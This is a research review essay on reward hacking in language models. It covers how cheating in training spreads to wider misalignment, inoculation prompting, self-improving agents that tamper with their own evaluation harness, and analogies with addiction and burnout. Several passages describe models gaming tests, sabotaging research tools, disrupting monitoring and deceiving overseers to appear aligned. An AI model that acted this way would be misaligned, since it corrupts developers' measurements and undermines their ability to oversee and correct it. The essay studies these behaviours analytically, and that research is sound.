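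The other two models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, did not learn to cheat from the documents alone. All four models learned to cheat when the prompt described the loopholes, but gpt-oss-120b became hardly any more misaligned. When Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, gpt-oss-120b again learned to cheat, yet its misalignment fell significantly. Learning to cheat is therefore not enough by itself to produce wider misbehaviour.

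The documents alone also made Olmo 32B and gpt-oss-120b more misaligned, before any reinforcement learning. Comparing only the original and final models would have made this increase look like a result of practice at cheating.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a more consistent effect in a different model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat. They also trained the same model in a version of the environment with the loopholes closed, and repeated each condition five times. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. This is good evidence of a causal link, though it comes from one model and one environment.

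Even the smaller step from one kind of cheating to another depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training models on some exploits and testing them on others. The training made the Qwen models better at the new exploits only when the researchers explicitly asked them to cheat, while the gpt-oss models cheated more whether or not anyone asked. Both families gained a skill, but only the gpt-oss models became more inclined to use it.

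### Giving a model permission to cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that training a model with strict warnings against cheating led to much more misalignment, while training it with prompts that allowed cheating greatly reduced misalignment. The model learned to cheat in either case, but when warned, it also learned to do something its developers had forbidden.

In inoculation prompting, developers tell a model during training that an unwanted behaviour is allowed, or even ask for it. They remove the instruction when training ends. They want the model to connect the behaviour with the instruction rather than adopt it generally.

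Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) illustrate the method with a harmless example in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters. Without inoculation, the model learned both habits. When the training prompt said that the model always spoke Spanish, the model answered in English after training but still often used capitals. Because the prompt already made Spanish answers likely, training did less to make Spanish a habit.

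The researchers' explanation is that telling a model it may cheat makes cheating less surprising, so training has less to change. Suppose a model would normally cheat on 1 percent of tasks, but on 60 percent if told that cheating was allowed. Training it to cheat on 99 percent multiplies the odds of cheating by about 9,800 without that permission, but by only 66 with it. A smaller change is less likely to affect how the model behaves in other situations.

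This explanation fits several results. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) found that the instructions that best brought out a fault before training were usually the best at preventing the model from learning it. Instructions about something unrelated worked much worse. But in one experiment, inoculation reduced cheating even though none of the instructions had made the original model cheat. The instructions may have made cheating more likely without making it common enough to observe, or some other mechanism may explain the result.

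Rewarding a model for cheating could also make it more dishonest and malicious if the texts it learned from associate cheating with those traits. Instructions that permit cheating would weaken this association, because the model would not be disobeying when it cheats.

Jose and Stastny tested whether a model's associations with cheating affect what else changes when it learns to cheat. They trained a model on invented documents in which AI systems that cheat prefer to judge actions by their consequences. After the model learned to cheat, it used this kind of moral reasoning more often. Neither the documents nor the cheating alone changed its reasoning much. The effects of learning to cheat therefore depend partly on what the model already associates with cheating.

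### How well inoculation works

Inoculation can be used to stop a model from cheating after training, or to stop the cheating from spreading to other misconduct. It can achieve the second aim even if the model goes on cheating. In Jose and Stastny's main experiment, models trained with permission to cheat learned to do so but were about as well aligned as models that had never learned to cheat. Tan and colleagues found that inoculated models could keep a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, while being much less misaligned elsewhere.

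The evidence on whether inoculation reduces cheating itself is mixed. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on programming answers that passed the visible test but failed on other inputs. The model later wrote more correct programs and cheated less when this training included inoculation than when it didn't. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated almost every time during training and almost never after the researchers removed the inoculation instruction. But *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports average cheating rates of 23 to 45 percent after inoculation, depending on the condition.

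Inoculation has not protected against wider misalignment in every experiment either. When Golechha and colleagues tried six instructions with Olmo 7B, the inoculated models did worst on the tests about framing a colleague and disrupting monitoring. They trained only one model with each instruction, so chance could explain some of the differences. They also used a setting that may have reduced misalignment in general, which would have made any benefit harder to see.

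Small changes in wording can matter too. In a test of whether models agreed with users' wrong answers, Wichers and colleagues found that an instruction to "behave as if" the user was correct worked much better than one to "respond as if" the user was correct. A developer would struggle to predict this difference and might discover it only after training.

In the experiment with Olmo 7B, models learned to cheat fastest when the instructions encouraged it. A developer who uses inoculation may therefore get more cheating during training but less harm from it later. This makes inoculation more suitable as a backup for loopholes the developer has missed than as a replacement for closing loopholes.

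In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) note that the fault can also return, because inoculation instructions are ordinary English and a user can type one. They trained models on harmful advice using an improved form of inoculation. When they later typed the training instruction, the models gave misaligned answers 12 to 32 percent of the time in the informative comparisons.

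Africa and Holmes replaced the English instruction with an invented word and removed that word from the model's vocabulary before use. This cut the rate to at most 8 percent in the same comparisons. In a separate test on reward hacking, the rate for one model fell from 14.7 to 1.6 percent. But the method failed for flattery and harassment, and they concluded that it hides unwanted behaviour rather than deleting it. They could still use access to the models' parameters to find prompts that brought back some of the behaviour in two of the three models.

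These limits matter because developers already use inoculation. Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic used it in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training, and as a backup against misaligned generalization in Claude Mythos Preview. A model that rarely misbehaves under ordinary prompts could still misbehave more often under prompts that resemble the ones from training.

### Teaching a model in advance that cheating is acceptable

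Developers can add a permissive instruction only to training they control. Jose and Stastny therefore tested whether a model could be prepared beforehand instead. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents saying that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses. They then trained it to cheat without permission in the prompt.

The documents led the model to speak more favourably of reward hacking, defend this view in debate and rate its own cheating more positively. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without the documents.

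Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the model's association between cheating and misalignment instead of breaking it. They did not test this explanation directly, and a larger or better set of documents might work. The result shows that a model can endorse a reassuring view of cheating and still learn the wrong lesson from it. Asking a model what it thinks about cheating is therefore a poor way to predict how further training will change it.

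### Tampering that survives from one version to the next

Tampering can also accumulate in the software around a model, even if the model doesn't change. A self-improving agent repeatedly edits its harness, the program that runs the model, scores its work and selects which version of the harness to keep. If an edit inflates the score, the agent may keep that version and build later ones on it.

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examines public records of four self-improving systems and ScientistOne, an automated research system that edits its workspace rather than its harness. It counts an edit as tampering if it breaks any of seven conditions, including that records match the results and that the agent stays within its permitted access. An edit that replaced the measured accuracy with a perfect score would count, whether or not the agent meant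 to deceive.

| System | Rounds with at least one suspected case | Average number of cases remaining in the final best agent |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | – |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 |

HyperAgents and DGM ran for 80 to 100 rounds, and some suspected tampering from the first ten rounds was still present at the end. In HyperAgents, 59 percent of all suspected cases affected the code that evaluates the agent's work. A fault in that code can distort every later decision about which version is best, so it does more lasting damage than a single cheat on a test.

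The exact rates are uncertain because an AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did the auditing. In a trial with planted edits, it found about 75 percent of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of the harmless edits. If each round contained ten harmless edits, each with an independent 6.3 percent chance of a false alarm, the auditor would flag 48 percent of the rounds without tampering. Ordinary edits may trigger fewer false alarms, since the researchers designed the planted harmless edits to resemble tampering. But false alarms can persist from round to round, as real tampering can.

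The audit also had no comparison group, so it cannot show that early tampering made later tampering more likely. Some faults may have survived because they raised the score, and others because they happened to accompany a real improvement. Either way, a later version can inherit tampering without learning to cheat, so developers who want to remove it have to inspect earlier changes as well as the latest one.

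### The objection that researchers built the loopholes

Many of these experiments made cheating unusually easy or attractive. Anthropic designed its 2024 tasks to reward increasingly serious dishonesty. Jose and Stastny used incorrect tests, and Golechha and colleagues removed the easier programming problems. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary training will produce sabotage.

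The objection that the experiments are artificial is less damaging to the causal claim. In the best-controlled experiments, the comparison models worked in almost the same environment but with the loopholes closed, so the environment's general artificiality cannot explain why only the cheating models became more misaligned. Models already in use also cheat, which shows that real training contains loopholes too.

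The design of an experiment can affect what a model learns from cheating. When a prompt describes a loophole and forbids its use, a model that exploits it practices disobeying people as well as earning reward. In ordinary training, a model may exploit a bad test without having been warned against it, or without realizing that the test is bad, so the cheating might spread less to tampering and sabotage. A developer who responds to cheating by forbidding it but leaves the loophole open could make the spread worse.

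Eshuijs and colleagues show how much such details can matter. They trained 11 language models, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to satisfy simulated users, half of whom wanted harmful encouragement or agreement with their political views. The models could earn high rewards without causing harm.

Larger models exploited the susceptible users less when acting as a therapist (a correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more when acting as a general adviser (0.81) or answering political questions (0.72). A developer who tested only the therapist setting would have concluded that larger models were safer. Most standard safety tests also failed to predict which models would learn to cause harm.

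That experiment measured how much worse the models treated users who rewarded harm than users who did not. This kind of misbehaviour is close to what training rewarded. The sabotaged research tool and the framed colleague are more worrying because they appeared in situations where nobody had rewarded such behaviour. Training on a faulty reward can produce both kinds, but only the second shows that misbehaviour has spread beyond what was rewarded.

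Evidence also comes from training that researchers did not set up to encourage cheating. OpenAI found that as capabilities training went on, its o3 model reasoned more about how people graded or oversaw its work, in games as well as in tests of ability and alignment. Such reasoning is not sabotage, but it gives a model more opportunities to find ways around oversight.

A model's written reasoning may not reveal the change. In some runs, Golechha and colleagues saw models try to solve a problem honestly in their reasoning and then submit a cheat. More generally, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let people monitor advanced models are weakening.

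## The comparison with addiction

Several writers have compared systems that tamper with their rewards and mislead the people who check them to people addicted to drugs. If the comparison is close, addiction research may already offer evidence about how such systems will behave and what can restrain them. The comparison is older than modern AI, since the term "wireheading" comes from an experiment that also shaped the study of addiction.

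### Rats that stimulated their own brains

The psychologist James Olds discovered by accident that rats would seek out electrical stimulation of the brain. Norgren (2015) recounts in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* that Olds, who had little surgical experience, placed an electrode well forward of its target in a rat's brain. The rat tended to return to the spot where it had been when Olds switched on the current. Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* that rats would press a bar to stimulate themselves.

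*James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) reprints Olds's account of an early test comparing the effect of brain stimulation with hunger. A rat that had not eaten for 24 hours stood on a T-shaped platform that had food in both arms. It received brain stimulation halfway along the right arm. The rat learned to go to that point and always stopped there without reaching the food.

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports rates of up to 7,000 lever presses an hour. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. Well-fed rats also crossed a grid to reach a lever, enduring more painful foot shocks than rats that had gone a day without food would endure to eat.

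Hibbard calls the delusion box a precise analogy to this experiment, because in both an action raises the reward directly. But not all the rats were insatiable. One with an electrode in the forebrain pressed the lever 1,000 times an hour when it had access for an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in 24 hours when it had access all day. The pressing could also stop quickly. After the experimenter turned off the current, the first rat tested with a lever pressed about seven times and went to sleep. People with addictions often relapse long after their last dose, so the rats are a better model of a captured reward signal than of addiction as a whole.

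### A learning signal that prediction cannot cancel

In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), the neuroscientist David Redish proposed a mathematical account of how a drug could come to dominate a person's choices. The account starts from temporal-difference learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which the learner estimates the future reward each situation leads to. After each step, the learner compares its estimate with what happened, then corrects it.

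Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, illustrates the idea with a drinks machine. Someone who pays for one can and gets two will be more willing to use the machine again. Someone who gets nothing will be less willing. Someone who gets exactly one can has nothing to learn, although the drink is just as pleasant. The rule is:

error = γᵈ × (R + V_new) − V_old

V_old ← V_old + η × error

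Here R is the reward, V_old is the learned value of the situation the learner just left, V_new is the learned value of the one it entered, and η is the learning rate. The factor γᵈ reduces the value of rewards that take longer to arrive.

Brief bursts of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, appear to carry the error. Dopamine cells fire after an unexpected reward but not after one that the animal fully expects. Cocaine and some other drugs raise dopamine by chemical means, whatever the animal expected. Redish therefore added a drug signal, D, and assumed that the error can never fall below it:

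error = max{γᵈ × (R + V_new) − V_old + D, D}

Suppose a lever immediately delivers an ordinary reward of 1 and nothing of value follows. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first press produces an error of 1 and raises the lever's learned value from 0 to 0.1. The next error is only 0.9, and the errors keep shrinking until the value settles at 1. If the lever instead delivers a drug with the same reward and a drug signal of 1, every error is at least 1, so the value grows by at least 0.1 at every use:

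| Number of uses | Learned value of ordinary reward | Learned value of drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.34 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 5.34 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 10.34 |

By the 47th use, the drug's learned value exceeds that of an ordinary reward worth 5, although the drug provides no more benefit than it did at first. This growth comes entirely from the assumption that no expectation can cancel the drug signal. Without that assumption, if the drug gave a reward of 2 instead of 1, its value would climb to 2 and stay there, because the learner would come to expect the extra amount.

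The model explains why a drug might gradually displace better rewards without making the user indifferent to them. In Redish's simulations, the learner chose the drug more often as it gained experience, but less often when the alternative reward was larger. People likewise choose cocaine less often when researchers offer them more money instead. The model predicts that such payments will work best early, before the drug's learned value has grown large.

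Redish considered it "highly unlikely" that the value grows without limit in a real brain, which probably compensates for repeated doses. In one version of the simulation, each dose reduced the effect of later rewards and drug signals by 1 percent. The drug signal in the example above could then add only about 10 to the learned value in total, no matter how often the person used the drug.

### Testing the model with blocking

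The model's clearest prediction concerns blocking. In blocking, a rat that has learned that a tone predicts food usually learns little about a light added to the tone, because the tone already predicts the food and leaves no error to learn from. If cocaine always produces an error, a rat should keep learning about new signals for cocaine even when an older one already predicts it.

*Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus* (Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler, 2007) tested this in rats and found that blocking did occur with cocaine. In another experiment, according to Redish, rats learned to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, and researchers then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. The model predicts that the remaining lever should gain value, because every dose adds to it, but the results did not fit this prediction either.

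Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) argued in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor* that cocaine was a poor test. Cocaine slows the removal of dopamine but inhibits the firing of dopamine cells, whereas nicotine increases the bursts that are supposed to carry the error. They gave some rats food and others nicotine, and measured the share of lever presses that went to a lever that switched on the second signal rather than to one that did nothing. With food, the share was 69 percent in rats that had not learned an earlier signal and 59 percent in rats that had, which is the usual blocking effect. With nicotine, the shares were 55 and 57 percent.

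Neither nicotine group clearly learned the second signal, so this result doesn't establish an absence of blocking. If rats learn nothing about a signal even without an earlier one, there is no learning to block. Jaffe and colleagues therefore looked separately at the seven rats that had responded most to the first nicotine signal. Their preference fell from 91 percent for the first signal to 74 percent for the second, which was not a statistically significant change. In the corresponding eight food-trained rats, a fall from 92 to 66 percent was significant. With so few animals, this difference in significance is weak evidence that the two groups learned differently.

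Redish takes the result as support for the view that the model describes only the minority of animals that become addicted. This is plausible, since most rats and people who take a drug do not lose control of their use. But this reading makes the model narrower than the 2004 version, which relied on what cocaine does to dopamine in general, and seven rats are too few to establish the narrower claim. *Disordered gambling* also points out that the model implies that only drugs can create an addicted state, although psychiatrists now recognize gambling as an addiction and it puts no chemical into the brain.

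### A drug in the game of Snake

*Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018) adapted the model to a learning program that plays Snake, a game in which a snake moves around a grid, grows when it eats, and dies if it hits a wall or itself. The grid was 8 by 8, and the snake began 4 squares long. Besides the usual seed, the snake could eat a "drug" fruit, which gave a larger reward but could make the snake much longer and so harder to steer.

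| Food | Points | Growth in squares | Points per square of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Drug, control condition | 0 | 0 | – |
| Drug, smaller reward | 30 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Drug, larger reward | 120 | 8 | 15 |

A snake that filled the grid by eating only seeds would earn 1,200 points. One that ate only drugs would earn at most about 450 points with the smaller drug reward and 900 with the larger. The researchers trained agents 20 times in each condition, for up to 22,000 rounds, and ran 100 tests of each. The agents in the control condition scored highest. Those in the two drug conditions reached a stable but lower score and ate slightly more drugs than seeds, although the difference was not significant.

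The experiment shows that a learner can settle for an immediate reward that lowers its total. It does not show what Redish described, because the agent can learn to expect the drug in Snake like any other reward, and the drug's value does not keep growing. Behzadan and colleagues note that more exploration could free the agents from their poor strategy, which suggests incomplete learning rather than a captured learning signal. The control agents also had an easier game, since bumping into a drug fruit did not lengthen their snake.

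The paper also derives a condition that should guarantee addictive behaviour, and states that the larger reward satisfies it. But with the paper's grid and discount factor, the condition requires a drug worth more than 55 seeds, and the drug in the experiment was worth 6. The behaviour could still appear even when the condition is not met, but the results do not confirm the derivation.

The experiment is also poor evidence about reward hacking because the drug-eating snake, unlike the boat in CoastRunners, scored low on the measure used to train it.

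### The addict as a single-minded optimizer

Nadia Mir-Montazeri, a doctor with experience on a psychiatric ward, and Jan Kirchner make a broader comparison based on behaviour rather than dopamine. They begin with "Dave", a composite of several patients, who starts taking drugs at 14 and becomes homeless after fights with his family. He keeps coming back in tears to ask for a few nights on the sofa. Each time, his family believes he has changed, and he then disappears with their money and valuables.

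Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner argue that as addiction progresses, a person loses interest in food, sex and friends and comes to resemble an agent that maximizes one thing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has listed five aims that would help such an agent, whatever its goal: preserving itself, protecting its goal from change, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and gaining resources. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner find three of these in addicts: gaining resources, improving technology and protecting the goal. Addicts do not generally try to become more intelligent, perhaps because that is harder.

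An addict needs shelter, money or prescriptions from people who want the drug use to stop and will not help if they expect it to continue. The addict can therefore gain by deceiving them into thinking it will stop, then returning to the drug after getting the help. An AI system that needed its developers' cooperation for a goal they opposed would have a similar reason to appear aligned.

The comparison with Bostrom's list is the weaker half of the argument. The essay concedes that protection of the goal is "a stretch", since its evidence is that drug-using circles reinforce drug use, not that individuals set out to preserve their desire. The claim about resources is also weak, because although addicts do obtain money for drugs, the essay describes them as rapidly using up their savings and relationships. A far-sighted optimizer in Dave's position would have kept his family's trust, because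 over the years it was worth more than anything he could take from them.

Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner acknowledge that the comparison has limits, since deception is common among people and animals without addictions, and AI researchers have no fully satisfactory definition of deception by an AI. Addicts are also comparatively easy for other people to understand because they are human, whereas an AI might disastrously misunderstand an instruction without intending to deceive. They therefore recommend using the comparison only for inferences within limits that other evidence has established.

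### Whether "addicts lie"

The essay calls it a central axiom of psychiatric practice that addicts lie. This is a generalization from clinical experience, and the essay supports it with a quoted passage that cites two earlier works. Clinical experience can mislead here because doctors on a ward meet people in crisis, often when those people need something, and are more likely to remember a lie they uncovered than an honest answer. A proper test would compare patients' reports with drug tests, both when honesty carries a penalty and when it does not, and would include patients without addictions who had as much to gain from lying.

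According to a footnote in the essay, addicts seem to lie only when they can gain from it, which suggests what such a test might find. Suppose a bed for the night is worth 5 points to Dave, and his family gives him one only if they believe he has stopped using drugs. If they catch him lying, he loses 3 points. Admitting that he still uses drugs gets him nothing, so lying is the better choice if the chance that they believe him is above 37.5 percent. If the family also offered him a less comfortable bed, worth 4 points, for admitting it, lying would be better only if that chance were above 87.5 percent.

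On this account, the conditions attached to help give people with an addiction as much incentive to lie as the addiction itself does. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that loses reward when it reports a problem. In Ozer and Nti's programming tasks, the guidance that stopped the cheating included an assurance that reporting a conflict was acceptable.

### Wanting without liking

Drugs and reward tampering both separate a signal from what it normally tracks. In the brain, this affects wanting more directly than pleasure. Redish describes experiments in which Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson measured rats' facial expressions of pleasure and disgust. Changing dopamine altered how strongly the rats sought a reward but not these expressions. Similarly, in studies of human brain stimulation, the stimulation people sought most was not always the most pleasant. The comparison with AI therefore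 does not depend on whether an AI can enjoy its reward.

In Redish's model of addiction, the drug acts on the error that drives learning, while an AI that tampers with its reward changes an input to that error. If the tampering sets the reward to 1 at every step, and each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the learned value rises to 10 and stops. An AI would be more like the drug user in Redish's model if a fault in its training program reinforced some action every time, whatever reward the system expected.

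Gambling may be a better comparison for faulty proxies, since its rewards reach the brain by the ordinary route. In 2007 Redish and colleagues modelled a gambler who learns from wins that a game is valuable but interprets a loss as a sign that the situation was different. Losses then do little to lower the value the gambler has learned to place on the game, which could be why gamblers explain them away. But gamblers usually lose money, while a successful reward hacker keeps earning points, so the gambler's mistake is closer to a faulty model of the world than to a faulty measure.

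### Persistence, cost and choice

Continuing despite harm is central to most descriptions of addiction, but it does not by itself show that anything has gone wrong. Redish gives the example of Kerri Strug, who vaulted on a sprained ankle at the 1996 Olympics. People who persist despite serious harm may simply care a great deal about what they are doing.

People use less of a drug when it becomes more expensive. Addicted people keep buying at higher prices than others do, but they also buy less once the price rises far enough. By contrast, an agent that cared only about the drug would cut its use only when it ran out of ways to pay.

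Results from experiments with rats also depend on how researchers measure value. In one common test, each reward requires more lever presses than the last until the rat gives up, and rats will press more for cocaine than for water sweetened with saccharin. But when they can choose between the two, most choose the sweet water.

*Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* explains that cocaine is a stimulant, so doses that build up during the test may make a rat work harder regardless of how much it values the next one. When researchers added a ten-minute delay after each reward to let the stimulant effect fade, rats worked about as hard for cocaine as for sweet water. Some of their apparent single-mindedness therefore came from the drug's effect on effort. A minority of rats do choose cocaine, and Redish reports that these rats will also cross an electrified area to get it.

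Many animals also stop when they have had enough. In one model, rats press a lever to keep the cocaine in their bodies at a particular level, much as a thermostat holds a temperature, so they press more often when each dose is smaller. A maximizer differs because it has no level at which more reward stops being worth having.

### The wish to stop

People with addictions often say they want to stop but continue using. A simple maximizer would not have this conflict, because it has only one ranking of its options. *Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2012) proposes that the brain makes decisions at several levels, from abstract plans down to habits, and that drugs gradually strengthen drug-seeking at the lower levels while the drug's value at the abstract level stays low. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging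 from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* applies the same idea to what researchers call a "self-described mistake", in which addicts respond strongly to drug-related choices but report valuing the drug much less than their responses suggest.

The way people discount the future could also produce the conflict. In experiments, people and animals behave roughly as if a reward of size r after a delay of d were worth r / (1 + kd), where k measures impatience. Suppose a cigarette is worth 10 points, and not smoking it brings a health benefit worth 30 points ten days later. With k at 0.5 per day, someone holding the cigarette values smoking it at 10 and the health benefit at 5, so they smoke it. Ten days earlier, the same person would have valued smoking at about 1.7 and the health benefit at about 2.7, and planned not to smoke.

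A standard reinforcement learner's preferences do not reverse in this way. It discounts rewards by a constant factor for each step of delay, so waiting changes the value of both options by the same proportion and does not change their order. Such an agent might choose a bad short-term reward, but it would not regret that choice in advance or try to prevent itself from making it.

Hibbard uses foresight to explain why he does not become a methamphetamine addict. His model of the world predicts that the drug would stop him valuing his health and his wife, and he judges that outcome by the values he has now. The same reasoning protects an agent from rewriting its own goals. It explains well why an informed person might refuse a first dose, but not why someone who already wants to stop takes another.

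The conflict matters for treatment because the patient already partly wants to change, and Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner describe that wish as essential to recovery. An agent with a single settled goal would have no such wish for its developers to work with. Language models sometimes call an action cheating and then take it, which looks like an addicted person doing what they themselves call a mistake, but this is not evidence that the models want to stop. They may have learned what to say about cheating separately from what earns reward.

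### Tolerance and declining ability

With repeated use, the body adapts to many drugs and needs more to get the same effect. The pleasant effect may shrink and the low afterwards may deepen, so a person increasingly takes the drug to feel normal. Their consumption can therefore rise because they are trying to maintain the same state, not because they want ever more. An ordinary learning program does not adapt to reward in this way, so a reward of 1 counts as much after a million steps as at the start, unless the program's designers have made it fade.

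Tolerance also weakens the case for runaway value, because in Redish's model it keeps the learned value of a drug finite. Anyone who cites the model as a warning about AI has to consider whether the AI has a signal it cannot learn to expect and, if so, whether anything limits that signal.

Addiction also tends to impair the abilities a person needs to keep deceiving others and obtaining drugs. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner see this as a natural limit on the harm an addict can do, and point out that AI has no such limit by default. The impairment also counts against their claim that addicts become more like rational maximizers as addiction progresses, because addicts get worse at planning while their aims narrow.

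An AI that takes control of its own reward can get worse at its intended task, as the small Llama model that graded its own summaries did. But it may keep or improve the skills that protect its reward, because those skills still bring it reward. Developers therefore have no reason to expect such a system to become too incompetent to defend that control.

### Habit, choice or disease

Addiction researchers disagree about what kind of process addiction is, and each account suggests a different comparison with AI. According to the habit account, repeated drug use shifts control of behavior from planning to automatic responses. Researchers test for this shift by making a reward unpleasant. If a rat presses a lever for cheese, they can pair the cheese with a substance that causes nausea. A rat that is planning will stop pressing because it no longer wants the cheese, while a rat acting from habit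 will continue.

Long training with ordinary rewards tends to produce habits, and several drugs seem to speed this up. But people with addictions also plan. Redish points out that someone who robs a shop to pay for drugs is not repeating a well-practised routine. *Evidence for Habitual and Goal-Directed Behavior Following Devaluation of Cocaine* reports signs of both habit and planning in rats that had taken cocaine for about six hours a day over several weeks.

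If drug use is mainly a habit, its closest AI counterpart is Turner's tidying robot, whose training strengthened a routine without giving it a goal. A habitual user or a robot like this would not look for a new route when someone blocked the old one. A system that models its grader and plans accordingly is the closer counterpart if drug use is mainly a choice. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner's argument about deception depends on this second account, because persuading a suspicious family requires predicting what they will believe.

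In the brain-disease account, addiction is compulsive use, loss of control and distress when the drug is unavailable, all caused by lasting changes in the brain. This is consistent with the high rate of relapse, but those changes involve stress and withdrawal, which have no clear equivalent in a learning program. Redish rejects a single explanation and calls addiction "a symptom, not a disease", because overvaluing the drug, quickly formed habits, false beliefs and impatience can each lead to it. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* (Manu, 2025) calls for models that take more account of psychology and the context in which people use drugs.

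In Redish's view, a treatment for impatience may not help someone whose drug use is a habit. Similarly, varying an AI's tasks may correct a narrow habit but leave reward-seeking unchanged.

### Which inferences survive

The safest conclusion from the comparison with addiction is that a learner can work exactly as it should and still come to prefer the worse option if something else drives its error signal. This follows from the equations of Redish's model, whether or not cocaine behaves this way in rats. Improving the learner would not help, and a higher learning rate would make the preference grow faster, so the remedy has to protect the error signal.

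The argument about deception also holds, but it depends little on the comparison with addiction. It requires only a conflict of aims, a need for help, and an ability to predict what the helper will believe. Addiction is one example, and an employee hiding a mistake is another. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner's practical advice from the ward is to watch what people do rather than rely on what they say. Tests of AI support this advice better than the ward does, since the models AISI tested did not reliably admit to cheating.

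Addiction cannot be used to predict how strong the behaviour will be in an optimizer or how it will develop. The evidence from rats and people does not show that capturing the reward signal always makes an agent single-minded, and the limits on human addiction come from bodies that tire, adapt and deteriorate.

Most addiction treatments also transfer poorly to AI. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner compare medicines that reduce craving to editing an AI's internal representation of reward, but note that such editing would need the system's cooperation or tight restrictions on what it could do. In motivational interviewing, a therapist asks patients which values matter most to them and how drug use fits with those values. This can work because the patient still cares about things besides the drug, such as honesty or love. Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner acknowledge that giving an AI such values is essentially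 the alignment problem.

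## The comparison with burnout

Writers on alignment use addiction to show how an optimizer can go wrong, but the argument about burnout is that it protects people from a failure to which AI would be exposed. This argument comes from a single online essay, which describes the connection as new to both psychology and AI safety and offers predictions rather than data.

### Burnout as a safety brake

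The essay starts from a common worry about AI, that a system could behave well during training while secretly pursuing another goal. Such a system would use good behaviour only as a tool, so pretending would cause it no inner conflict.

According to the essay, people cannot keep up this kind of pretence for long. Their basic drives, such as the needs for rest, company and meaning, belong to the body and its hormones. The planning part of the mind can adopt a role that conflicts with those drives, but it cannot delete them and can only suppress their signals, which takes constant effort and keeps the body under stress. Eventually the person burns out and can no longer pursue any long-term plan. On this account, evolution thereby made it nearly impossible for a highly capable person to sustain a harmful deception.

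A person who could gain by betraying a friend might lose weeks of sleep over it. An AI's principles and planning would both be software, so it could delete a principle that stood in its way and keep working at full ability. The essay therefore recommends keeping an AI's basic rules in protected hardware that its planning could not alter and that could halt forbidden actions. The argument covers only systems that can modify their own objectives, and excludes language models whose parameters stay fixed after training.

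Two older essays describe a similar mechanism in people without applying it to AI. In Anna Salamon's *Ayn Rand’s model of “living money”; and an upside of burnout* (2024), the conscious planner gains willpower when the actions it chooses satisfy deeper drives in the long run. If too many of its choices fail to do this, it runs out of willpower, and the drives no longer respond to its plans. Logan Strohl's *My Model Of EA Burnout* (2023) argues that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can, burn out because they serve the values they think they should have and neglect the ones they do have. Both models are based on personal experience, and Strohl calls the model of EA burnout incomplete.

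Strohl's main example is a person who gives up friends and hobbies to help prevent nuclear war and pandemics, and ends up unable to act at all. If the mechanism is real, it can stop someone trying to save lives as easily as someone deceiving a friend.

### What the term covers

The World Health Organization (WHO) defines burnout much more narrowly than the essay does. WHO's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) describes it as a syndrome that results from chronic stress at work and has three dimensions: exhaustion, mental distance from the job or cynicism about it, and reduced effectiveness. WHO does not classify burnout as a medical condition and says the term should not be applied outside work. The essay also counts depression, anxiety and dissociation as parts of the same collapse, so evidence about burnout at work supports only some of what it claims.

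The claim that suppressing a drive uses up the body's energy is also hard to check. Researchers usually measure burnout with questionnaires about how people feel, and someone can feel drained without being short of metabolic energy. Shoman, Rousson and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Assessment of Factors Associated with Exhaustion, the Main Symptom of Burnout*, note that burnout has no well-established biological markers.

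### What causes it

Shoman and colleagues combined 65 studies that measured working conditions first and exhaustion at least four months later. A correlation of 0 in this table would mean no relationship, and 1 or −1 a perfect one:

| Factor | Correlation with later exhaustion | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | 0.38 | Moderate |
| Conflict between work and family | 0.36 | Low |
| Emotional demands | 0.34 | Very low |
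| Lack of support from coworkers | 0.27 | Moderate |
| Lack of control | 0.17 | Moderate |
| Value congruency (how well a worker's values fit the job) | −0.27 | Very low |
| Fairness | −0.35 | Very low |

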